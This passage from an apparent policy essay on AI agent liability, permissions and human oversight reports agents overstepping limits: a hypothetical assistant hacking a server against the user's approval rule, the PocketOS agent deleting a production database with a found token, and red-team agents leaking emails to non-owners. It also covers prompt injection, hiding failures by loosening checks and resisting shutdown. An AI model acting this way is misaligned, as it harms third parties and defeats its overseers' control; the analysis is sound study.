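These objections shift attention from the agent's act to the decision to deploy it, which is often the right place to look. A car manufacturer that puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour can hardly plead ignorance when it crashes. But taking a foreseen risk isn't always wrong. Suppose a bank's tests show that its payments agent misdirects one payment in 10,000, while its clerks misdirected one in 1,000. The bank knew that errors would occur, but replacing the clerks was still reasonable. A customer whose rent is misdirected cannot point to anything the bank should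 have done differently. Matthias anticipated this appeal to statistics and considered it no answer, because a good average does not rule out a particular error. The objections therefore succeed only against reckless deployers.

Another reply is that a defendant in a negligence case does not need to have foreseen exactly what would happen. IMDA distinguishes the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it came about. Courts generally ask whether the first two were foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody could have expected, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed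 it may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that the agent could cause financial losses.

What surprises people about AI agents is often how they cause harm, so this rule closes much of the gap. How much it closes depends on how a court describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" covers almost anything a trading agent could do wrong, while "loss from theft" might excuse the company. IMDA acknowledges that the line can be hard to draw, and that general-purpose agents may one day cause types of harm that nobody foresaw.

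*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests using an AI system's own predictions as evidence that harm was foreseeable. If an agent rated an action as dangerous before taking it, the danger was at least knowable. But if no person saw the prediction in time, it is weak evidence that anyone could have prevented the harm.

### Whether an organisation can be to blame

Even if no individual was at fault, the organisation may have been. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy at every level. Yet the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster, because the carelessness was spread across the whole company.

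List argues that the company itself was to blame. In his account, anyone or anything can be responsible if it can judge right from wrong and act on that judgement, has the information it needs, and controls its own choices. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through its board, its compliance department and its procedures for acting on what they learn. Outsiders can also challenge its conduct and get reasons in reply.

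The same reasoning applies to a bank that deploys an AI lending agent. The procurement team might assume that the risk team will test the agent on forged payslips, while the risk team has been told that the supplier already did. Neither team has behaved badly, but the bank has released an agent that nobody tested for fraud. A regulator can reasonably blame the bank without first finding an employee at fault.

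An organisation can be blamed only if it did something wrong. List warns against concluding that a group must be responsible simply because nobody else is. If an unforeseeable surge of pedestrians causes a stampede, and neither the police nor the council made a mistake, nobody is to blame. Likewise, a bank with sound procedures is no more to blame for a freak error than a careful person would be.

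List accepts that an AI system may cause harm even when everyone involved with it has been diligent. He therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that transferring responsibility in this way can fill a responsibility gap only by applying independently justified principles of group responsibility, so AI needs no special principles. But even if the transfer adds nothing to moral theory, it would let an injured person know whom to pursue.

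### Whether a gap matters

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016). Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided its makers reduce the risk as far as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it.

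Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, but they worry about who decides which ones. Engineers may honestly believe they have done enough when the public would disagree, and courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define what counts as reasonable medical care. Standards for building a bridge are well established, but people still dispute what reasonable care in building an AI agent involves.

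In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen a numerical tolerance so that the program finishes, which would hide the evidence that something was wrong. A scientist could take the same shortcut, but she knows that a colleague might notice and that it could end her career, and this influences her before she acts. As Kolt also observed, the agent has nothing comparable to lose. Engineers may later retrain it or shut it down, but that prospect does not deter it the way possible dismissal deters the scientist.

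One reply is that nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment. The airline and the manufacturer answer for it, and the threat of liability makes them careful. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but points out that the threat affects an AI agent's behavior only through the limits, checks and monitoring that a company has set up in advance.

A company that replaces employees with AI agents loses a safeguard, because each employee had a personal reason to hesitate before doing something improper. This loss is not a further reason to think that nobody is responsible, but the company now has to build a substitute. If a company pays nothing for accidents once it has taken reasonable care, it has little financial reason to do more.

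### Alice's agent breaks into a server

IMDA's working group tested these ideas on a hypothetical case. A company, Y, sells a personal assistant that operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Y warns in its terms that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for them. A customer, Alice, keeps her contact and credit card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent access to it. She also tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

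Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that time, so the agent cannot open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage, costs Z money, and exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent wrote in its reasoning that this was a high-impact action that called for Alice's approval, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

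To get compensation for negligence, Z and its customers must first show that someone owed them a duty of care. The working group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. But Singapore's courts also require a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, and Z's customers have no connection with Y or with the developer of the underlying model. A court might be reluctant to recognise what would amount to a duty to the whole world.

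If a duty exists, the claimants must show that someone failed to take reasonable care.

| Party | Possible precautions | Difficulty in finding fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, add guardrails against illegal acts and disclose known weaknesses | Guardrails have limits, and the developer cannot foresee every use |
| Provider of the browser tool | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool correctly carried out the clicks that the agent selected |
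| Y | Test the agent for unsafe behaviour and give users a way to approve its actions | Y could have done this and still not prevented the break-in |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first and monitor its work | She gave that instruction, and constant monitoring would be a heavy burden |
| Z | Maintain good security, perhaps including defences against agents | Z already met the industry standard |

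Causation is also difficult to establish. The agent's reasoning suggests that clearer instructions from Alice would have made no difference, because the agent referred to her instruction and then overrode it. But a model's written reasoning does not always accurately record how it reached a decision. Finally, the loss may be too remote, since breaking into a server is a disproportionate way to book a class.

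The working group recognised that the break-in could have happened even if everyone involved took reasonable care. In that case Z and its customers bear their own losses, although they had no part in choosing the agent and gained nothing from it.

That outcome depends partly on what people knew at the time. The group finished its discussions in May 2026, and in July an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer would now find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent hacking a third party to complete its task. Each well-known incident makes the next one of its kind more foreseeable, so particular gaps tend to close over time. This does not help the first victims or solve the problem of duty.

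### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, Z and its customers would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The working group considered a version in which the model developer, the system provider and the deployer share liability from the start. A claimant could sue any of them, and the three would divide the cost according to how much control each had. To spare the claimant a long wait, the law could require one of them to pay first and recover the others' shares later. The group thought it would be hard to decide which companies to include and which should pay first.

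In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The case established that a landowner who brings something onto land that is likely to do damage if it escapes can be liable without having been negligent. Some members of the group saw a useful analogy with an agent that exceeds its instructions, while others objected to classing AI agents as dangerous things. *Solicitors Journal* compares AI systems to animals. In common-law countries, a keeper is usually liable for a domestic animal only if she was at fault or knew it was dangerous, but is strictly liable for a wild one. A tool with narrow permissions resembles the domestic animal, and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions resembles the wild one.

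Opponents of strict liability in the working group had two main concerns. An agent's mistake can spread unpredictably, so companies would face losses they could not estimate in advance. Strict liability could also weaken the incentive to be careful, because Alice would have less reason to supervise her agent, and companies that invested in testing would be just as liable as those that did not. The point about testing seems overstated, since a company that tests thoroughly should have fewer accidents and therefore pay less. Other members replied that even careful companies knew their agents were unpredictable when they released them.

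The law could limit strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, cap damages, or restrict how far along the chain of harm liability extends. If that last limit were narrow, Z might recover its losses but the victims of identity theft might not. This would shield companies from open-ended claims but leave losses with the people least able to protect themselves.

Strict liability compensates victims without making anyone culpable. It may produce less explanation than negligence does, because a company that disputes negligence has to show a court what precautions it took, while one that is liable regardless of fault can pay and say very little. An institution that pays for its agent's mistakes may therefore still owe a regulator or the public an account of them.

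Better Markets, an American advocacy group, expects courts to move towards strict liability for companies that deploy AI agents, especially after a major failure. One of its main examples, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, is weak support because the tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care.

### What legislation would change

The European Union has gone furthest in imposing liability without fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage that defects cause. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

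The directive would help some of the people whom negligence law leaves without compensation. If the lift accident happened in France, the injured visitor could claim against the company that made the AI agent without proving that the company had been careless. In England she could not, because strict product liability there generally excludes standalone software.

She would still have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But an agent that makes far fewer mistakes than people do may not be defective just because it made one. Manufacturers can also avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can remove this defence. Where it remains, it reopens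 the responsibility gap for truly unforeseeable behaviour.

The directive would do little for the claimants in Alice's case. An agent that breaks into a server to book a class is probably defective, but the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover Z's lost business or the purely financial losses of the identity theft victims. It also does not make a bank or hospital liable merely for using someone else's defective agent.

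A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. Medsker and Virmani cite its withdrawal as part of a wider regulatory retreat. The withdrawal matters most to people who have a good claim but cannot get the evidence. The proposal would not have helped anyone when nobody was at fault.

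The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft that has not become law, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer. The clause seems meant to protect people like Z and its customers. Developers are in the best position to change how a model behaves, but they know little about how each of their customers will use it. If a bank gives an agent far more access than it needs, making the developer pay for the result gives the bank no reason to be more careful. A workable law would need to divide the cost between developers and their customers.

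### Insurance

Insurance can spread losses that were nobody's fault across society, and Matthias mentioned it alongside taxation for this purpose. List expects strict liability to encourage owners and operators to buy insurance. Insurers could also make institutions more careful by charging less to those that test their agents properly and limit the agents' permissions.

However, AI agents are difficult to insure. Insurers estimate risk from past claims, and there are few so far. Insurers also rely on accidents happening independently, but thousands of agents built on one model may share a fault. Better Markets cites a British survey of financial firms in which three companies accounted for more than 40% of the AI models in use.

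An insurer worried about such losses can exclude AI from its policies. An exclusion removes the uncertainty of "silent AI" cover, but the institution must then pay out of its own funds. A large bank could probably afford to, but a small law firm might become insolvent before its client received anything. Strict liability would therefore be more reliable if the law also required companies to hold insurance or enough money to pay claims.

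### Making the AI system itself liable

A more radical proposal is to make AI systems legal persons. The European Parliament raised the idea of electronic personality for robots in 2017. Companies are a precedent, since they are legal persons without being human. List saw no reason in principle why an AI system could not one day meet the same conditions for responsibility as a company, although he thought existing systems were not moral agents.

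Making an AI system a legal person adds little as a way of compensating victims, because the system has only the money that someone gives it. If Y could make its assistant a separate legal person with £1,000 in the bank, Z's losses would exhaust the fund, and Y might be better protected than before. A law could prevent this by requiring more money or insurance, but it could impose the same requirement on Y directly.

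Punishing the system would also be difficult. A fine deters a company because its owners and managers care about money. For a penalty to deter an AI agent in the same way, its developer would have to make it care about losing something, such as its ability to keep operating. DeBardeleben warns that such an agent might resist shutdown or hide its mistakes.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that legal personality could also draw attention away from the people who design, sell and use these systems. This already happens with companies, whose managers sometimes escape blame for what the company did. But a company has directors whom a parliament or regulator can question or remove. If an AI system were a legal person, a parliament or regulator that wanted to change its behaviour would still have to deal with the people who control it.

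## Permissions and delegated authority

The people who control an AI agent can limit what it does before anything goes wrong. Organisations already do this with staff. A hotel gives a new purchasing assistant a card with a spending limit and a list of suppliers, rather than full access to its bank account, and her manager can cancel the card.

Suppose the hotel uses an AI agent to buy its supplies instead. A complete permission would have six parts:

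- Grantor. The finance manager grants it, and she cannot grant more than the hotel lets her spend herself.
- Agent. It covers this purchasing agent, and no other software that happens to hold the hotel's passwords.
- Acts. The agent may order food, linen and cleaning products from 12 approved suppliers.
- Amount. It may spend up to £2,000 a day.
- Duration. The permission ends on 31 March unless the manager renews it.
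- Revocation. She or the duty manager can cancel it at any time, with effect from the next order.

The last two are easy to neglect because they make no difference on the day the agent starts work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its payments, email and contracts, and never reviews that access after launch. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity.

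The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out most of the uses that interest banks and public bodies, as well as the payroll agent at Terminal 3.

### What an agent can do, what it is told to do and what it may do

Suppose the hotel's card works at any shop and has a limit of £10,000, but the agent isn't permitted to buy ovens or to spend £5,000. If the chef tells it to buy a £5,000 oven, the agent has the technical ability and an instruction to do so, but not the authority. If the hotel relies on the agent to detect this, the purchase may go through anyway.

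It may also have to pay for the oven if it led the supplier to believe that the agent had authority to buy one. So the limit has to block the order, because forbidding the purchase in a policy document is not enough.

Many deployers write their limits into the agent's prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave. A language model takes in the prompt, the user's request and any documents it opens as one body of text, and generates its next action from all of it. A rule in that text makes a forbidden action less likely, but if the model produces the action anyway, the rule does nothing to stop it. This can happen in several ways:

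- The rule may not clearly cover the case.
- An attacker can hide a contrary instruction in a document, such as a supplier's invoice. Security engineers call this prompt injection.
- The agent may lose the rule during a long task. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* includes the case of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, whose agent deleted her emails in February 2026. She had told it to confirm before acting, and she later said that the instruction had dropped out when the agent condensed its history to save space.
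- Some agents can edit the files that contain their own instructions.

An enforced limit works outside the model. For example, the hotel's payment system can reject any order that takes the day's total above £2,000, whatever the agent has read or concluded. The cyber agencies also recommend having a second AI agent check new tasks against policy. This is better than a prompt alone because an attacker must fool two systems, but the second agent can also misread a rule.

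### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, had written rules for its coding agent. On 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers depended on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened.

The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its credentials failed to match. It looked for others and found a token in an unrelated file. A token is a string of characters that software uses as a password. The agent used it to tell Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and its recent backups.

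Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could delete anything else. He restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers stood at the counters of rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted its rules and wrote that it had broken all of them. Its answer, like a model's written reasoning, is poor evidence of why it acted. The wording of one rule is more informative. It prohibited destructive "git commands" (git is a tool for managing code), but the agent had deleted the volume by sending a request to Railway's servers, which the rule did not literally cover. Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the token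 system and the cloud provider's checks.

Crane also complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed, but accepted that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes are limited to a particular team or project. Crane needed a token with limits on its actions, so that it could change a domain but not delete a volume. Railway did offer more detailed permissions, but through a system designed for outside apps.

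Railway later recovered the data. Deletions requested by software had taken effect immediately, but Railway now delays them for 48 hours so that users can cancel them. Deletions through its website already had that delay.

It is hard to say who authorised the agent to delete the database, because Crane did not know what the token he issued allowed, and Railway, which set the permissions for tokens, did not know what he wanted this one for.

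### Making a permission enforceable

An order for bed linen can show how the hotel would turn its permission into something that software enforces.

First, the hotel gives the agent its own identity. It enters the agent in a register, records the finance manager as its owner, and issues it a cryptographic key, a secret that lets it sign requests in a way nobody else can imitate. The hotel's systems refuse any unregistered agent. Forkast's *What is agent identity* describes much the same arrangement for a procurement agent.

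A common shortcut is to let the agent log in as an employee. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, warns that shared credentials leave gaps in accountability. If the agent uses the manager's password, the records show that she ordered the linen, and she can't easily prove otherwise. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) would also tie the agent's identity to its current code and model, and verify both at every critical operation. If the supplier replaced the model, the identity would no longer match, and somebody would have to decide whether the new version should keep the permission.

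Next, the hotel gives the agent only the access its task requires, a rule called least privilege. The agent needs stock levels and order forms, but not guest records or payroll. Excess access matters more with AI agents than with staff, because most employees never try to open systems they have no reason to use. NIST points out that an agent may try many routes to its goal and use whatever credentials it finds on the way, as the PocketOS agent did.

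When the agent is ready to order, the hotel's system issues a credential that expires after, for example, ten minutes. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. A newer protocol, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, requires the holder to prove that it also has the agent's key, so a stolen copy is useless. Expiry also means the system has to check the permission again before it issues a new credential. The cyber agencies describe a customer-support agent that kept relying on approvals granted when it started up, which let an attacker reach account functions that should have required a fresh check. But expiry does not stop the agent itself from misusing a credential while it is valid, and ten minutes would have been more than enough time for the PocketOS deletion.

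A signed mandate can show the supplier that someone at the hotel wanted the linen. The finance manager signs a digital document authorising up to 40 sets of white double bed linen at no more than £45 a set, for delivery by Friday. The supplier or payment company checks her signature and compares the order with the terms. If anyone alters the terms afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses two kinds of mandate. A customer who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance. Advance conditions leave more to interpretation. If the agent buys scratchy polyester sets at £44 each, it has kept to the mandate, though the manager would never have chosen them.

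Estonia has a comparable system for human representatives. People and companies can electronically record a mandate that lets someone else use a public online service for them, and the service checks the mandate before it lets the representative act. The system works because Estonians have state-backed digital identities that every service recognises, and AI agents have no equivalent. A business may be unable to tell a customer's agent from the customer, particularly if she has given it her password.

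The purchasing agent might also pass part of the job to another agent. Singapore's framework advises against letting agents delegate their authority. The cyber agencies would allow delegation with approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. A draft standard called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the original authority along the chain of agents, so that no agent can pass on more than it received.

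That principle works well for access to files but is not enough for money. Suppose the purchasing agent gives each of its three helpers a limit of £2,000 a day. No helper has more authority than the purchasing agent, yet together they can spend £6,000. To keep the original cap, they must share one budget, and a central system must count every order before it goes through.

Much of this technology already exists, and NIST regards most of the problems as old ones that agents make worse. Agreement on how to apply the technology to agents is less advanced. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, describes the identity and access systems that agents depend on as still maturing. In February 2026 the NCCoE, a NIST centre, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking what information an agent's identity should contain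 and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the centre was still inviting comments on what the project should cover.

### How much a spending cap protects

Suppose the finance manager reviews the agent's orders once a week. If everything it buys is worthless, the hotel loses at most 7 × £2,000 = £14,000 before she looks. In general, the maximum loss is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days between checks.

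| Daily cap | Checked daily | Checked weekly | Checked every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £500 | £3,500 | £14,000 |
| £1,000 | £1,000 | £7,000 | £28,000 |
| £2,000 | £2,000 | £14,000 | £56,000 |
| £4,000 | £4,000 | £28,000 | £112,000 |

A daily cap of £500 with a check every four weeks exposes the hotel to the same maximum loss as a daily cap of £2,000 with a weekly check. Which is better depends on how the hotel spends. If it needs £400 of supplies every day, the lower cap doesn't block any of its orders and saves the manager three checks a month. If it needs £1,900 of food before a wedding and very little for the rest of the week, the lower cap would block an order it needs, so the higher cap with more frequent checks is better. At the higher cap, going from weekly to daily checks would cut the maximum loss by £12,000. If each check takes an hour, the manager would spend six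 more hours a week on them.

Even as a limit on spending, £14,000 is slightly too low. If the cap resets at midnight and the manager checks at noon on Mondays, the agent can spend £2,000 on Monday afternoon, £12,000 from Tuesday to Sunday, and £2,000 the following Monday morning, for a total of £16,000. A cap on any 24-hour period would prevent this. The £14,000 figure also depends on the manager recognising a bad order when she sees one and being able to stop the agent immediately. Each day of delay can add another £2,000.

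This calculation leaves out other losses. The agent could email the guest list to a stranger without spending anything. It could sign a three-year laundry contract at £1,900 a month, which would count as £1,900 on the day but commit the hotel to £68,400. It could also spend nothing because it failed to order food for the wedding. If a chain of 30 hotels used the same agent with the same fault, the chain could lose £420,000 a week without any hotel exceeding its cap. A sensible permission would therefore also restrict the data the agent can send and the length of any contract it can sign, and the chain would need its own cap.

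### Whose instructions count

The hotel's permission also does not specify who may give the agent instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) showed why this matters. They gave six AI agents email accounts, a chat service and largely unrestricted control of their own virtual computers, then invited 20 researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the agents. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change or withdraw its permissions, and everyone else was a non-owner.

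Aditya, a researcher with no authority over an agent called Ash, told it that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it sent the text of nine emails unrelated to him. Other agents ran commands and transferred files for someone who was not their owner, and refused only requests that looked plainly suspicious. One agent declined to reveal a Social Security number when asked directly, but then disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked to forward the whole email.

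Ash needed access to the mailbox to do its job, so a system that checked only the agent's permissions would have found nothing wrong. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a privilege persuades a program that has the privilege to use it for them. The remedy is to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's, so that Ash could have shown Aditya only what Aditya could have opened himself.

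Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not measure how often they occur. They also gave the agents far more freedom than a bank would, and the software was at an early stage. So the study is not evidence against narrow permissions and may strengthen the case for them. But if the hotel's agent accepted orders from anyone who emailed it, it would have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A waiter could have it buy him £2,000 of groceries a day from an approved supplier.

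### Harm within the limits

In another test, a non-owner asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with her approval it wiped its own email set-up. Ash's owner had to reinstall the set-up, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. The result was absurd even though Ash had permission to change anything on its own computer.

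Permissions contribute to accountability by limiting the damage and giving a forum somebody to question. If the hotel's owners ask the finance manager why she set the cap at £2,000 and chose those 12 suppliers, she can explain, because those were her decisions. She could not explain them if, like Crane, she had not known what she was granting.

Questions about the agent's own choices are harder for her to answer. Suppose it bought all its vegetables for three months from the most expensive of the approved suppliers, with every order within the cap. If the owners ask why the hotel overpaid, she can show that the agent was allowed to place the orders, but that does not justify them. She could require it to take the lowest quote, but then it would buy from a supplier whose lettuce arrives brown. She could add a rule for each problem she discovered, but eventually the agent would be following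 a fixed script and the hotel would no longer need an AI system to do its buying. As long as she leaves the agent some judgement, she will need another way to check whether it used that judgement well.

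## What a human in the loop can and cannot do

The finance manager could check the purchasing agent's judgement against her own. When she does so makes a great difference:

- Before the act. The agent prepares an order and waits for her approval. She is in the loop.
- During the act. The agent places orders by itself while she watches a screen, and she can cancel an order or stop the agent. She is on the loop.
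- After the act. She reads the month's invoices. She can return the linen or change the agent's instructions, but the guests have already eaten the fish.

If she is busy and does nothing, an order that needs her approval waits, while an order she is only meant to be watching goes through. This makes approval seem the safest of the three, and much of the advice on AI agents recommends it for important actions, but it protects the hotel only if she would refuse a bad order.

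### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the agent proposes to buy 60 kilograms of salmon for a wedding. To review the order properly, the manager needs time to read it, the guest count, and enough competence to know that 60 kilograms is far too much for 80 people. She also needs the authority to refuse the order, and must not be penalized for refusing.

Reviewers often lack some of what they need to challenge an AI system. A commentary in FedScoop, a news site about US government technology, warns that a person can satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement on paper without the information, expertise, time or institutional support to do so.

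Penalties for refusing are easy to overlook because they are rarely official. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, a reviewer with a daily target has a reason to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

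### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Researchers can measure the first kind of error by asking people for their own answer, showing them the system's answer, and counting how often they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, discusses this measure and notes that the evidence on time pressure is mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method to compare people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that the system fails to flag, which is the more worrying error when an agent reports that everything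 is fine.

People can also adopt a system's errors without noticing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who asked participants to make pretrial decisions from case files. Some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

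Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and found that people could not reliably do the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies gave the public false reassurance and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He proposed that an agency should have to show why an algorithm is appropriate and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

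Later research partly supports his pessimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Many of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four had all tested experts on realistic tasks. Where studies did find the bias in experts doing their normal kind of work, the evidence was much weaker.

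So a skilled claims handler may review an AI system's work much better than the early experiments suggest. But the experts studied usually judged one case at a time, and someone supervising an AI agent may face hundreds of requests a day.

### How often people approve what an agent proposes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That does not prove users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

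Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check by a separate AI classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

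The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

Only six testers refused a command that the automated check had allowed. Together, the testers and the check would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the check alone.

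The test results warrant caution, partly because Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if it can work with fewer interruptions. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, whereas a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the test results. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose how to run Claude Code, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

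The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts a task. Some of those rejections are presumably matters of taste, but they show that people do push back when asked a question they care about and can answer. A developer knows what she wants her program to do, but she may have no opinion about one of the many commands needed to build it.

Anthropic made the automated check the default on several of its plans in August 2026, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

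### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose an insurer's AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day on travel claims. It requests receipts, makes payments and refuses claims. A reviewer who needs two minutes to check an action and has six hours a day for the work can check 180. The insurer would need 56 reviewers to check everything (10,000 ÷ 180, rounded up).

If 1% of the actions are wrong, the agent makes 100 errors a day. Reviewers who caught only 13.6% of them, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, would let 86 through. Experienced claims handlers would probably do better, but they would have to catch 80% to match an automated filter with that catch rate. Used alone, that filter would still miss 20 errors a day, or 7,300 a year.

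The insurer could have people check only what the filter flags. If the filter also flags 2% of the 9,900 correct actions, the reviewers receive 80 errors and 198 false alarms, which is work for two people. They would find it easier to stay alert, because more than a quarter of the cases they see would be actual errors.

They would never see the other 20 errors. A third reviewer could check a random sample of 180 of the actions the filter passed, but she would find an error only about once every three days. Her sample would mainly help estimate how many errors the filter misses. Few of the affected customers would get their money back as a result.

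Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that approval becomes a formality at such volumes. They distinguish the authority to approve a decision from the capacity to understand it. When a decision goes ahead and nobody has both, they call the result a responsibility vacuum. Their argument concerns decisions that are irreversible or where mistakes have serious consequences, and they developed it for software teams in which people approve code that AI agents have written.

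Romanchuk and Bondar compare G, the rate at which agents produce decisions, with H, the rate at which a person can properly check them. For a single reviewer at the insurer, G is 10,000 a day and H is 180. If she had to approve every decision, she would have about two seconds for each. Romanchuk and Bondar expect her to stop reading the claims and rely on a substitute, such as a green tick from an automated test. Nobody could detect the change from the insurer's records, because an approval looks the same after two seconds of review as after two minutes.

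Their paper is a conceptual argument and contains no measurements. They predict a sudden change once G exceeds H by some margin, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so lack of time is only part of the problem.

Full review is also possible, but expensive. If claims handlers used to spend ten minutes on each action, the insurer would have needed 278 of them to do the work that 56 people could now check. It could keep a fifth of them as reviewers and still save a great deal. But a competitor with two reviewers would save more, and the number of reviewers must keep rising with the agent's workload.

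Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated tests makes the vacuum worse, because reviewers look at the test results instead of the decision. This may be true even if the tests work well. The insurer could make fewer mistakes while its reviewers understood less about what they approved. Customers as a whole would be better off, but a customer who asked the reviewer to explain a refusal would get a poor answer.

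Romanchuk and Bondar describe three options for an institution in this position. It can slow the agent to a rate that people can check, make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system, or let the system act autonomously and accept liability as an organisation. Under the batch approach, the insurer's head of claims would answer for a month's 300,000 actions. She could explain to a regulator why she chose the filter and what error rate she accepted, but she would need the records to explain most of the individual decisions.

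### The moral crumple zone

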